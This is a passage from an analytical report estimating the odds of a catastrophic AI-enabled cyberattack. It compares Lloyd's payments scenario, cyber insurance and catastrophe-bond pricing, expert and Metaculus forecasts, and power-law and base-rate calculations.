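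Modellers can work out one event in detail, simulate a large number of invented events to get a range of probabilities, or start from a real event and make it worse, as Halstead and Righetti did with WannaCry. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for international financial supervisors, found that insurers typically rely on simulations from specialist firms. The three major firms' models can give different results for the same set of policies. In 2022 the Bank of England's insurance regulator tested insurers against a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. It then called on the industry to develop a consensus on how likely such extreme losses were, which suggests that the insurers' estimates differed a lot.

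### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

The best-known recent scenario, which Lloyd's (2023) published with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is an attack on the world's payment systems. Attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial companies use to verify payments. Tens of thousands of networks receive the update. Customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments, and banks stop lending to one another. The attackers also divert money to their own accounts, and it takes months to discover and repair the damage. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* points out that it is odd for the attackers to move money through a system that can no longer clear payments.

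The loss is the world output that the attack would prevent over five years, though Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions, weighted by their probabilities:

| Version | Lost output | Stated probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (inferred from the average) | 0.50% | About $46 billion |
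| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | $3.5 trillion on average | 3.94% | About $140 billion |

Lloyd's gives the $140 billion as the expected loss. Dividing it by $3.5 trillion gives 4%, which matches the sum of the three probabilities.

Lloyd's is unclear about what period the 4% covers. It describes the three probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also labels them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make them yearly chances. If 3.94% is the yearly chance, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9606⁵, or about 18%. If it is the five-year chance, the yearly chance is about 0.8%.

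Both readings are very pessimistic compared with Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, which imply a yearly chance of about 0.5% for a worm that causes $100 billion in damage. Even the mildest version of Lloyd's scenario would cost 22 times as much as that worm.

Little evidence supports the probabilities. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's says it used historical references and a review of publications, and admits to relatively few precedents. It also gives good reasons to doubt the scenario. Most payment companies run their own software, with few common dependencies, and keep consumer payments separate from lending between banks. An attack would therefore have to be "extremely sophisticated" to spread through the whole system. According to The Record, Lloyd's acknowledges that attacks like these "have never been seen". The British government's worst case for the financial system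 was an attack on a single network, and the government gave even that a remote chance.

Actual cyber incidents have so far done much less damage. *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (World Economic Forum, 2024) reports the International Monetary Fund's finding that no cyber incident had yet been systemic. It puts financial firms' direct losses since 2020 at $2.5 billion. That is roughly a thousandth of the loss in the mildest version of Lloyd's scenario.

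The first step of the scenario is believable because NotPetya's makers put malware in a software update. Attackers would find it harder to make separate systems fail together. The scenario may help a bank plan for a long payments outage, but the 4% is unsuitable as a forecast.

Lloyd's also has a commercial interest. Insurers in its market sell more than a fifth of the world's cyber cover, and its announcement contrasts the trillions at risk with the small size of the cyber insurance market. Insurers and modelling firms have little reason to publicise a mild scenario. Many scenarios come without probabilities. "Business Blackout" gave none, though Lloyd's did give some this time.

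### Have insurers added AI?

Lloyd's scenario predates the 2026 advances in AI hacking. Newer publications from insurers and financial authorities mostly explain how AI could spread losses, without pricing a particular AI attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry most that attackers could use AI to find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many banks before anyone can respond. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that costs may favour attackers, but that the medium-term effect depends on who gets the best models and enough computing power to run them.

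Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, sound calmer. Swiss Re thinks AI is "amplifying the risks we already know", according to *AI turbocharging old cyber threats, Swiss Re warns*. In 2025, Munich Re called the AI risks in ordinary cyber policies manageable, but that was before Mythos Preview. Currat and colleagues warn that existing stress tests may miss a case in which one AI model finds and exploits thousands of flaws across connected systems.

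The commercial models also seem to be behind. In the first half of 2026, CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* called on catastrophe modellers to start including AI. Laux and colleagues have since set out two ways to do this. Modellers can treat AI as something that improves attackers' methods, or as the shared technology that fails, for instance if thousands of companies rely on one flawed model. Laux and colleagues also drew up a grid of AI events against types of insurance policy, meant to show which policies would pay. Hinton's *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (2026) notes that they left every square blank, because whether a policy pays depends on each insurer's wording.

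CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives odds for a bad year in terms of the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. It estimates a 25% chance that the ratio will rise 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits of 30 points. Global cyber premiums are about $16.4 billion in 2026, according to Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026), so a 30-point rise would cost insurers about $5 billion. A year that insurers consider extreme could therefore be far from a catastrophe for the economy. CyberCube also notes that the ratio rose by 30 points across the American industry in 2019, when ransomware attacks increased sharply. That is a reason to suspect that CyberCube's odds are too low, though one such year doesn't refute its model.

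### What do the policies leave out?

Cyber insurance policies exclude many potentially catastrophic attacks. Currat and colleagues list war, terrorism and hostile acts by states among the common exclusions. Policies also often exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables, and they generally don't pay for physical damage or injuries. If a foreign government blacked out 100 million people for a week, a typical insurer could refuse most claims on two or three of these grounds.

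NotPetya did much to shape these rules. About 85% of its insured losses came through property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, and they settled in 2022 after years of dispute over whether a war exclusion applied. Since NotPetya, Lloyd's has required insurers in its market to make clear whether each policy covers cyberattacks, and to exclude some state-backed attacks even outside a war. Courts may not have tested these newer exclusions yet. Applying them also requires working out who attacked, and investigators of the supermarket freezer attacks may never be able to do that. Insurers would usually cover damage from a worm released by a criminal, and might cover an attack that an AI agent carried out without anyone ordering it.

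Insurers also cap each payment. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* reports that large companies buy an average of about $120 million of cover in the United States and $90 million in Europe, and that about ten losses a year exceed the American figure. The attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3 billion. A $120 million policy would have paid 4% of that, and no more if the damage had been ten times as great. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the policy's premium about how likely the larger loss is.

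Swiss Re argues, in a study published with the London School of Economics in September, that extreme accumulation of losses "by definition" exceeds what the private sector can bear (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). According to the study, three companies process 97% of the world's credit card transactions, and three controlled 70% of cloud infrastructure in 2024. The study proposes that governments, insurers and investors each take a layer of the losses.

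Swiss Re would benefit if taxpayers covered the top layer of losses, and it supports its claim with the words "by definition" rather than with a measurement. The claim is more convincing for larger attacks. If insurers covered a tenth of the losses from a $100 billion attack, they would pay $10 billion, or about 60% of a year's cyber premiums. That would be painful but affordable, since they paid about four times as much after Hurricane Katrina. A tenth of the $3.5 trillion in Lloyd's scenario would be $350 billion, more than 20 years of cyber premiums.

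### Why did prices keep falling?

Cyber insurance rates, meaning the price of a given amount of cover, fell by about 13% worldwide in 2025 and 5% in 2026, according to Swiss Re figures in Reinsurance News. Cover is now about 17% cheaper than in 2024. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI威脅驟增十倍？* that global rates fell in the second quarter of 2026 for the twelfth quarter in a row.

In October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in a television interview that AI-related cyber risk had risen tenfold, especially since the release of Mythos, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). His bank was one of the first to get access to the model through Project Glasswing, so he may know about flaws that insurers don't. But the figure sounds more like an impression than a measurement.

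The losses that insurers usually pay for can't have risen tenfold. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* puts insured cyber losses in 2025 at $4 billion to $6 billion. Ten times that would be $40 billion to $60 billion a year, about three times the industry's premiums, and insurers would be losing money quickly. They are still broadly profitable, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*. The chance of a rare, enormous attack could still have risen tenfold, because insurers' accounts wouldn't show the increase until such an attack happened.

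Prices have also fallen for reasons unrelated to how dangerous attackers are. S&P Global Ratings attributes the falls mainly to competition among insurers with plenty of capital, and credits better security at insured companies for much of the industry's profit. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports that reinsurance prices for cyber losses fell 32% in January 2026, the steepest fall on record, again largely because of surplus capital. That was three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the fall can't have been a response to the model.

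Ransomware claims rose throughout 2019, but CyberCube says that insurers only recognized the change when they saw their annual accounts in early 2020. They then raised prices sharply. Insurers base prices largely on past claims, which works well for ordinary ransomware but badly for an unprecedented attack. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, doubts that current prices and policy terms adequately cover AI-related risks, according to 吳.

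Currat and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether cyber insurance is too cheap or too expensive. Some experts think insurers charge extra because they are uncertain, while others think they charge too little because no truly systemic event has happened. Both could be right if insurers charge too much to cover ordinary attacks and too little to cover rare, extreme ones.

### What do catastrophe bonds imply?

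A catastrophe bond lets an insurer pass its worst losses to investors. The investors hand over money at the start and receive interest. If the insurer's losses from one event exceed a stated threshold, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Prices of these bonds are better evidence about extreme losses than ordinary premiums are, because small losses don't affect them.

The British insurer Beazley sold the largest cyber bond so far, worth $300 million, in December 2025. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* lists three classes:

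| Class | Beazley's loss that the class helps cover | Modelled yearly chance of reaching it | Modelled yearly loss to investors | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |

These thresholds are for Beazley's own losses, so they have to be scaled up to estimate damage to the whole economy. Suppose Beazley has a tenth of the cyber insurance market, and insurers together would pay for a tenth of the damage. A $1 billion loss to Beazley would then correspond to $10 billion for all insurers and $100 billion in total damage, with a yearly chance of about 1%. Both fractions are guesses. If insurers paid for a quarter of the damage, the same loss would correspond to only $40 billion in total damage. The bond also covers only claims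 Beazley has to pay, so a state attack that its policies exclude wouldn't count towards the threshold.

Investors seem to expect larger losses than the model does. On average, they receive 6.84 times the modelled loss in extra interest, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. The average for all catastrophe bonds sold in that quarter, most of which cover natural disasters, was 2.44 times. If cyber investors wanted only that multiple, their average extra interest of 8.83% would imply an expected loss of 3.6% a year, against 1.39% in the model. This probably exaggerates the difference, because investors tend to demand a higher multiple for rarer losses. They may also charge more for a risk they don't understand well.

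The multiple was even higher in 2024, at 10.71. The fall could mean that investors had become less worried, or that more of them were competing to buy.

The cyber bond market is too small to settle the question. Tradable cyber bonds totaled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis. By mid-July 2026, insurers had sold only one new cyber bond that year, a $35 million issue by Hannover Re that pays out after major cloud outages. S&P Global Ratings says sales were low mainly because ordinary reinsurance was cheap, though investors remain cautious about extreme losses.

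The January 2027 reinsurance renewals will be the first January renewals since Mythos Preview. If the price of cover rises sharply for extreme losses but not for ordinary ones, that would suggest that reinsurers now take the risk of extreme losses more seriously.

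## What probabilities do forecasters give?

In a 2026 survey, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' probability for a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack must be lower, because the 62% also covers other events, such as an air crash caused by faulty AI. Published probabilities for related events range from less than 1% to 80%, largely because the forecasters answered very different questions.

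### The survey of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about disasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median superforecaster gave 70%, while the public gave 35%.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated when the event would happen if it happens at all. On that condition, both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures by each group's overall probability of the event gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for the experts, and 18% and 35% for the superforecasters. These results are approximate because the product of two medians isn't always the median person's answer.

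Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The institute's summary ranks these causes but doesn't give their shares. If cyberattacks accounted for a third of the total, the experts' estimated chance of such an attack by 2050 would be about 21%, but that share is a guess. The figure would also include attacks that killed 50 people and did little financial damage.

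The panel's forecasts of ordinary cybercrime will be much easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. The median expert expects that yearly total to rise to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

### Questions about state attacks

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The combined estimate from 67 forecasters was 4% just before the question closed, and the event did not happen.

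The damage threshold was very low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million was enough. AI-written phishing emails counted as use of AI. But a government, a large security company or a similar body had to link the attack to a state. The rules also excluded shutdowns that victims ordered purely as a precaution, so the Colonial Pipeline shutdown would not have counted even if a government had used AI to carry out the attack.

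The rules also excluded Poland, so the December 2025 attack on its energy sites did not count. The attacks on American water systems came in late July, weeks after the deadline. The "no" is therefore weak evidence about how active state hackers were.

An earlier question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024), set a higher threshold. The attack had to cause physical damage or casualties and target energy or transport in a NATO country, with or without AI. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 6% in late 2025 for the 18 months to April 2027. The December attack damaged industrial equipment in Poland, a NATO member, so the event may have happened within three months. That depends on whether the Russian government was responsible and whether disabling a controller through software counts as physical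 damage.

### What do Metaculus users think?

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can write a question or make a forecast. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this a 0.5% probability. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023), 132 forecasters gave a 0.4% probability to a major attack that used a language model in some important way by the same deadline. Neither event happened. Both questions closed long before the advances of 2026, so these forecasts provide almost no evidence about the risk now.

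The number of forecasters behind a probability matters. The 19% forecast on another question, Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), came from three people.

On a question still open in late 2025, 41 forecasters apparently gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion in damage before 2032. Any such malfunction should also meet the much lower threshold in the institute's survey, yet the experts' answers there imply only about a 16% chance of reaching it by 2031. Unless the survey's full wording excludes many malfunctions, the two groups disagree sharply about the risk from AI.

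### Other estimates from 2026

The highest estimate for the next year comes from Bridgewater, a hedge fund. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reports that the firm is managing money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. It also reports that the number of zero-days attackers use has roughly doubled since the first downloadable models with strong hacking skills came out, and that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days.

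These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't show how much damage the worst one would do. Attar and Habib also state the odds without a dollar threshold. If they meant $100 billion, their estimate would be at least six times the worm model's rough yearly chances, which range from 0.5% to nearly 5%. They may mean a much smaller loss. A fund may also plan for a disaster it thinks less likely than one in three, because being unprepared would cost it so much.

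*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) repeats Bridgewater's figure and reports interviews with more than 50 leaders, all of whom expect highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. Their view comes without a probability, as does the AI companies' talk of an event within 6 to 12 months. The leaders could also be right if there were many costly attacks but no catastrophe.

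*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views. For 18 of 24 AI risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if current practices continued. They ranked "weapons & cyberattacks", a category that also includes biological and nuclear weapons, among the five most severe risks.

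The damage threshold in that study resembles the one for a catastrophic cyberattack, but a harm could count as catastrophic without meeting it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. The answers also depend on how the organisers divided up the risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all had the same underlying cause.

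The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecasts of four leading AI models on 10 September. These put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The institute's expert panel had given 2% by 2050. Few cyberattack scenarios involve nearly that many deaths, so these figures have little bearing on the chance of a $100 billion attack. The models also forecast harm from cyber incidents at lower thresholds, but those forecasts are for the combined harm from many incidents.

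### The forecasts side by side

| Event and threshold | Deadline | Forecasters and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute panel, May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | End of 2050 | Four AI models, Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026 | 6% |
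| State-attributed, AI-enabled attack on G20 infrastructure; a two-hour outage is enough | Before 1 July 2026 | 67 people, RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the close | 4% (did not happen) |
| Russian cyberattack on NATO energy or transport with physical damage or casualties | April 2027 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, late 2025 | 6% |
| G20 infrastructure disaster above $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 | 84 people, Metaculus, 2023–2024 | 0.5% (did not happen) |
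| Major cyberattack that uses a language model in an important way | End of 2024 | 132 people, Metaculus, 2023–2024 | 0.4% (did not happen) |
| Large-scale cyberattack with generative AI as an important cause | End of 2025 | 3 people, Metaculus, 2025 | 19% |
| Significant US blackout from a cyberattack on AI systems | End of 2027 | Apparently 45 people, Metaculus, late 2025 | 11% |
| AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | Apparently 141 people, Metaculus, late 2025 | 80% |
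| AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | Apparently 41 people, Metaculus, late 2025 | 40% |
| Catastrophe from a given AI risk, such as 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2030 | 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |
| "Economically destabilizing" cyberattack | November 2027 | Attar and Habib, November 2026 | About 33% |

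Converting the forecasts to yearly probabilities makes them comparable despite their different deadlines. If an event has probability p over n years and is equally likely in each year, its yearly probability is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

- **The experts' 62%:** the survey closed about 24.5 years before the end of 2050, so the yearly chance is 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5), or 3.9%.
- **RAND's 4%:** the question was open for 194 days, or 0.53 years, so the yearly chance would be 1 − 0.96^(1/0.53), or 7.4%.

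Forecasters gave 4% when only a few days were left for an attack to happen before the question closed, so the figure doesn't convert to a meaningful yearly rate. The second calculation would be valid only if they had given 4% when the question opened.

Even with an opening forecast, the comparison would be misleading because the two forecasts cover different events. It would seem to imply that a two-hour disruption is only about twice as likely as a disaster with 50 deaths. RAND counted only attacks in 19 countries, carried out by states using AI, while the institute's question covers the whole world and doesn't require an attacker. A fatal accident involving an AI-controlled train could count only for the institute, and a two-hour failure of a government website only for RAND.

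### How far can these numbers be trusted?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. But Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, found limited evidence that this skill carries over to AI, distant dates or events unlike past ones. A forecast of an AI disaster by 2050 involves all three.

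Forecasters also get very little feedback on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible attacks a 0.4% chance, another gives each a 4% chance, and the second is right. It would take about 74 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack. Too few questions have closed to show which forecaster is more accurate.

More evidence is available on forecasts of AI's abilities, which have often been too low. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Asking experts instead of superforecasters might not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were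 about equally accurate across 38 questions from that tournament.

Forecasters have been particularly poor at predicting AI's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking-contest problems, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. Similarly, the median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but AI had already done so.

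Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the harm it will do. Some gave low odds to AI-enabled attacks by the end of 2024 or by July 2026, and those attacks didn't happen. Faster progress would also affect some forecasts more than others, so multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't correct them. In the institute's 2026 survey, the experts' forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 was about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but their probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5% rather than 1%.

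Small differences in wording also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with anchoring (staying close to a number one has just seen) and biased selection of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report from its panel after a critic found an error about how it had framed a question, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, which is different from estimating the probability of an outcome. Forecasters could also reasonably disagree about whether an attack met the 50-death threshold if it delayed care at hundreds of hospitals and researchers found 60 excess deaths a year later.

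Few people know enough about both hacking and AI to make these estimates well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much AI helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. The worm survey had the same difficulty. It included only a handful of experts, and they disagreed widely.

The best human forecasts are also out of date. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* warns that its survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the Hugging Face incident. The Forecasting Research Institute had finished its survey five weeks earlier, so its panel hadn't seen that incident, the attacks on American water systems or the release of GPT-6 Astra. The institute's AI forecasters run every week, but surveying the same human panel again would better show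 how much these events changed people's minds.

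## How should decades without a catastrophe count against these forecasts?

Thirty-five years without a catastrophic cyberattack make it unlikely that the risk averaged more than about 9% a year, but they are consistent with 3%, 1% or 0.1%. The record of smaller attacks suggests the risk was very roughly 0.5% to 3% a year before 2026. The 35 years are no guide to how much AI has added to the risk since then, because nearly all of them came before AI could write good exploits.

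### What can 35 quiet years prove?

Thirty-five years have passed without a catastrophe since 1991, when Schwartau warned Congress. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, independently of other years, then the chance of a year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of 35 such years in a row is (1 − p)^35.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of 35 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
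| 1% | 70% |
| 3% | 34% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 33% | Less than one in a million |

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the highest annual risk, p, that fits a record of n years without a catastrophe reasonably well. Statisticians usually set this limit at the risk that would give the record only a 5% chance of occurring. That chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the limit is about 3/n. For 35 years, the rule gives an upper limit of 8.6%, close to the exact answer of 8.2%, but neither figure is a best guess of the risk.

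Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess for the chance of an event next year, which is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n years. With no catastrophes in 35 years, that is 1/37, or 2.7%. The formula treats every annual probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with a catastrophe and one without. Because the record contains no real catastrophes, the estimate depends heavily on the imaginary one. Another common version counts each imaginary year as half a year and gives 1.4%.

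Both rules also require the risk to stay the same, but far more of the economy depends on computer networks now than in 1991. If only the last 20 years count, the upper limit rises to about 14% and Laplace's estimate to 4.5%.

The decades without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a constant annual risk of one in three, but Bridgewater gave that figure for the coming year because it thinks AI has changed the situation. They are much weaker evidence against the worm model's rough range of 0.5% to nearly 5% a year. At an annual risk of 0.5%, 35 years would pass without a catastrophe 84% of the time, compared with 17% of the time at 5%. Someone who had thought these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about five to one, but the higher one is still a real possibility.

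### Estimating large attacks from smaller ones

Smaller attacks happen often enough for researchers to estimate how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in damage cuts the frequency by the same factor. If one attack a year does more than $1 billion in damage, the yearly rate of attacks above $100 billion is 100^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means that attacks this large are more frequent.

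| Tail exponent | Each tenfold increase in size makes attacks rarer by | Yearly rate above $100 billion | Chance of 35 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 times | 6.3% | 11% |
| 0.74 | 5.5 times | 3.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 0.1% | 97% |

Several published fits put the exponent below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found 0.7 ± 0.1, but they measured the number of people whose personal details each breach exposed, not the financial loss. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and also found exponents below 1 in most business sectors.

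An exponent below 1 gives a power law an infinite mean. With an exponent of 0.74, attacks ten times as large are 5.5 times as rare, so they add 1.8 times as much to expected losses. Each further tenfold increase in size adds more still, so the total never stops growing. Real damage can't be infinite, so the power law must fail at some size, and the expected loss depends heavily on what that size is.

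The most relevant fit is recent. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150, linked to more than 5,000 claims. Because insurance payments are a poor guide to total damage, they ranked the incidents by number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The exponent was 0.74. (One equation prints the power as −1.74, but the result matches −0.74.)

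The largest incident was the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that the theft cost $2 billion, and that an incident a hundred times as large, costing $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average.

The 206-year wait is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data. The waits have a standard deviation of 621 years, so a few extremely long ones pull the average up. The central exponent implies a shorter wait. If a MOVEit-sized event comes every 4.2 years, as estimated, a $200 billion event comes about every 127 years and a $100 billion event about every 76 years, which is a yearly risk of 1.3%. If MOVEit cost only $1 billion, the yearly risk of a $100 billion event falls to 0.8%.

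These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Two other curves, in which very large events become rare faster than under a power law, fitted the claims slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. The number of victims is also a rough measure of damage, since a worm that wipes a company's computers can cost it far more than a data theft.

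A list of past losses provides a partial check on these forecasts. *Rewriting History* (2026) expands Johansmeyer's earlier list to 24 events from 1998 to 2024. In 2025 dollars, 22 of them cost at least $1 billion, and 10 of those cost at least $10 billion. If the same share of those 10 had reached $100 billion, there would have been four or five catastrophes, but there were none. Either losses become much harder to increase above $10 billion, or the figures are wrong.

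The figures are probably wrong. Many of the early ones come from mi2g, and Halstead and Righetti suspect that these may be at least ten times too high. Johansmeyer unconvincingly treats other experts' criticism of mi2g as a sign of its credibility. If every pre-2005 figure is cut to a tenth, 16 events reach $1 billion and three reach $10 billion. That implies an exponent of 0.73 and a yearly rate of about 2% for $100 billion events. At that rate, 27 years without such an event is more likely than not.

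### Is there a ceiling on the damage?

Most cyber damage is easier to repair than storm damage. After Hurricane Ida, for example, crews had to reach tens of thousands of damaged sites, some of them behind debris. Writing in War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer calls the reversibility of cyber damage a natural constraint on losses. Defenders also react during an attack. Henderson and colleagues point out that companies switched off their computers as news of NotPetya spread. But Halstead and Righetti note that attackers can reduce this protection by delaying the destructive part of a worm until it has infected many machines.

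In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling and his co-authors estimated the economic losses from six extreme scenarios. They assumed how far and for how long each would reduce the output of different industries, then traced the effects on other industries. The estimated losses to the United States ranged from $0.5 billion for a cloud outage to $62 billion for an attack on hospitals, or at most 0.3% of GDP.

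These results cover six chosen scenarios, so they don't establish an upper limit on losses. The cloud outage scenario costs at most $1.3 billion, less than either main estimate of the cost of the accidental CrowdStrike failure. The hospital estimates vary tenfold with the speed of recovery, and Eling warns that past data are too sparse to determine the largest possible loss.

A ceiling could also lie above $100 billion. Suppose the exponent is 0.74 and no attack can do more than $150 billion in damage. If attacks that would have exceeded this ceiling don't happen at all, the yearly rate above $100 billion falls from 3.3% to 0.9%. But if those larger attacks still happen and their damage stops at $150 billion, they are still catastrophes, and the rate stays at 3.3%. Repair and defensive reactions seem more likely to shrink the largest attacks than to prevent them, so they reduce the expected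 loss more reliably than the chance of a catastrophe.

### Has AI changed the odds?

The risk was changing long before 2026. Events from 1998 to 2004 caused 82% of the losses in Johansmeyer's list, though the inflated early figures exaggerate the decline. The list has only one event from 2009 to 2016 but four from 2023 and 2024. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes events as becoming more frequent but less severe.

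Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if AI has not significantly changed it and 10% if it has, a tenfold rise like the one Jamie Dimon claimed. If q is the probability that AI has changed the risk, the estimate for the coming year is (1 − q) × 1% + q × 10%.

Each quiet year then lowers q, the probability that the annual risk is 10% rather than 1%. Bayes' rule gives the new value by weighting each possibility by how likely it made the quiet years. Ten quiet years have a 35% chance if the annual risk is 10% and a 90% chance if it is 1%. If q starts at 50%, ten quiet years lower it to 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.90), or 28%.

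| Initial belief that AI has raised the risk tenfold | Estimated yearly risk now | Estimate after ten more quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

In this calculation, the eight months without a catastrophe since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview lower q only from 50% to about 48%, so waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a very slow way to find out whether AI has changed the risk.

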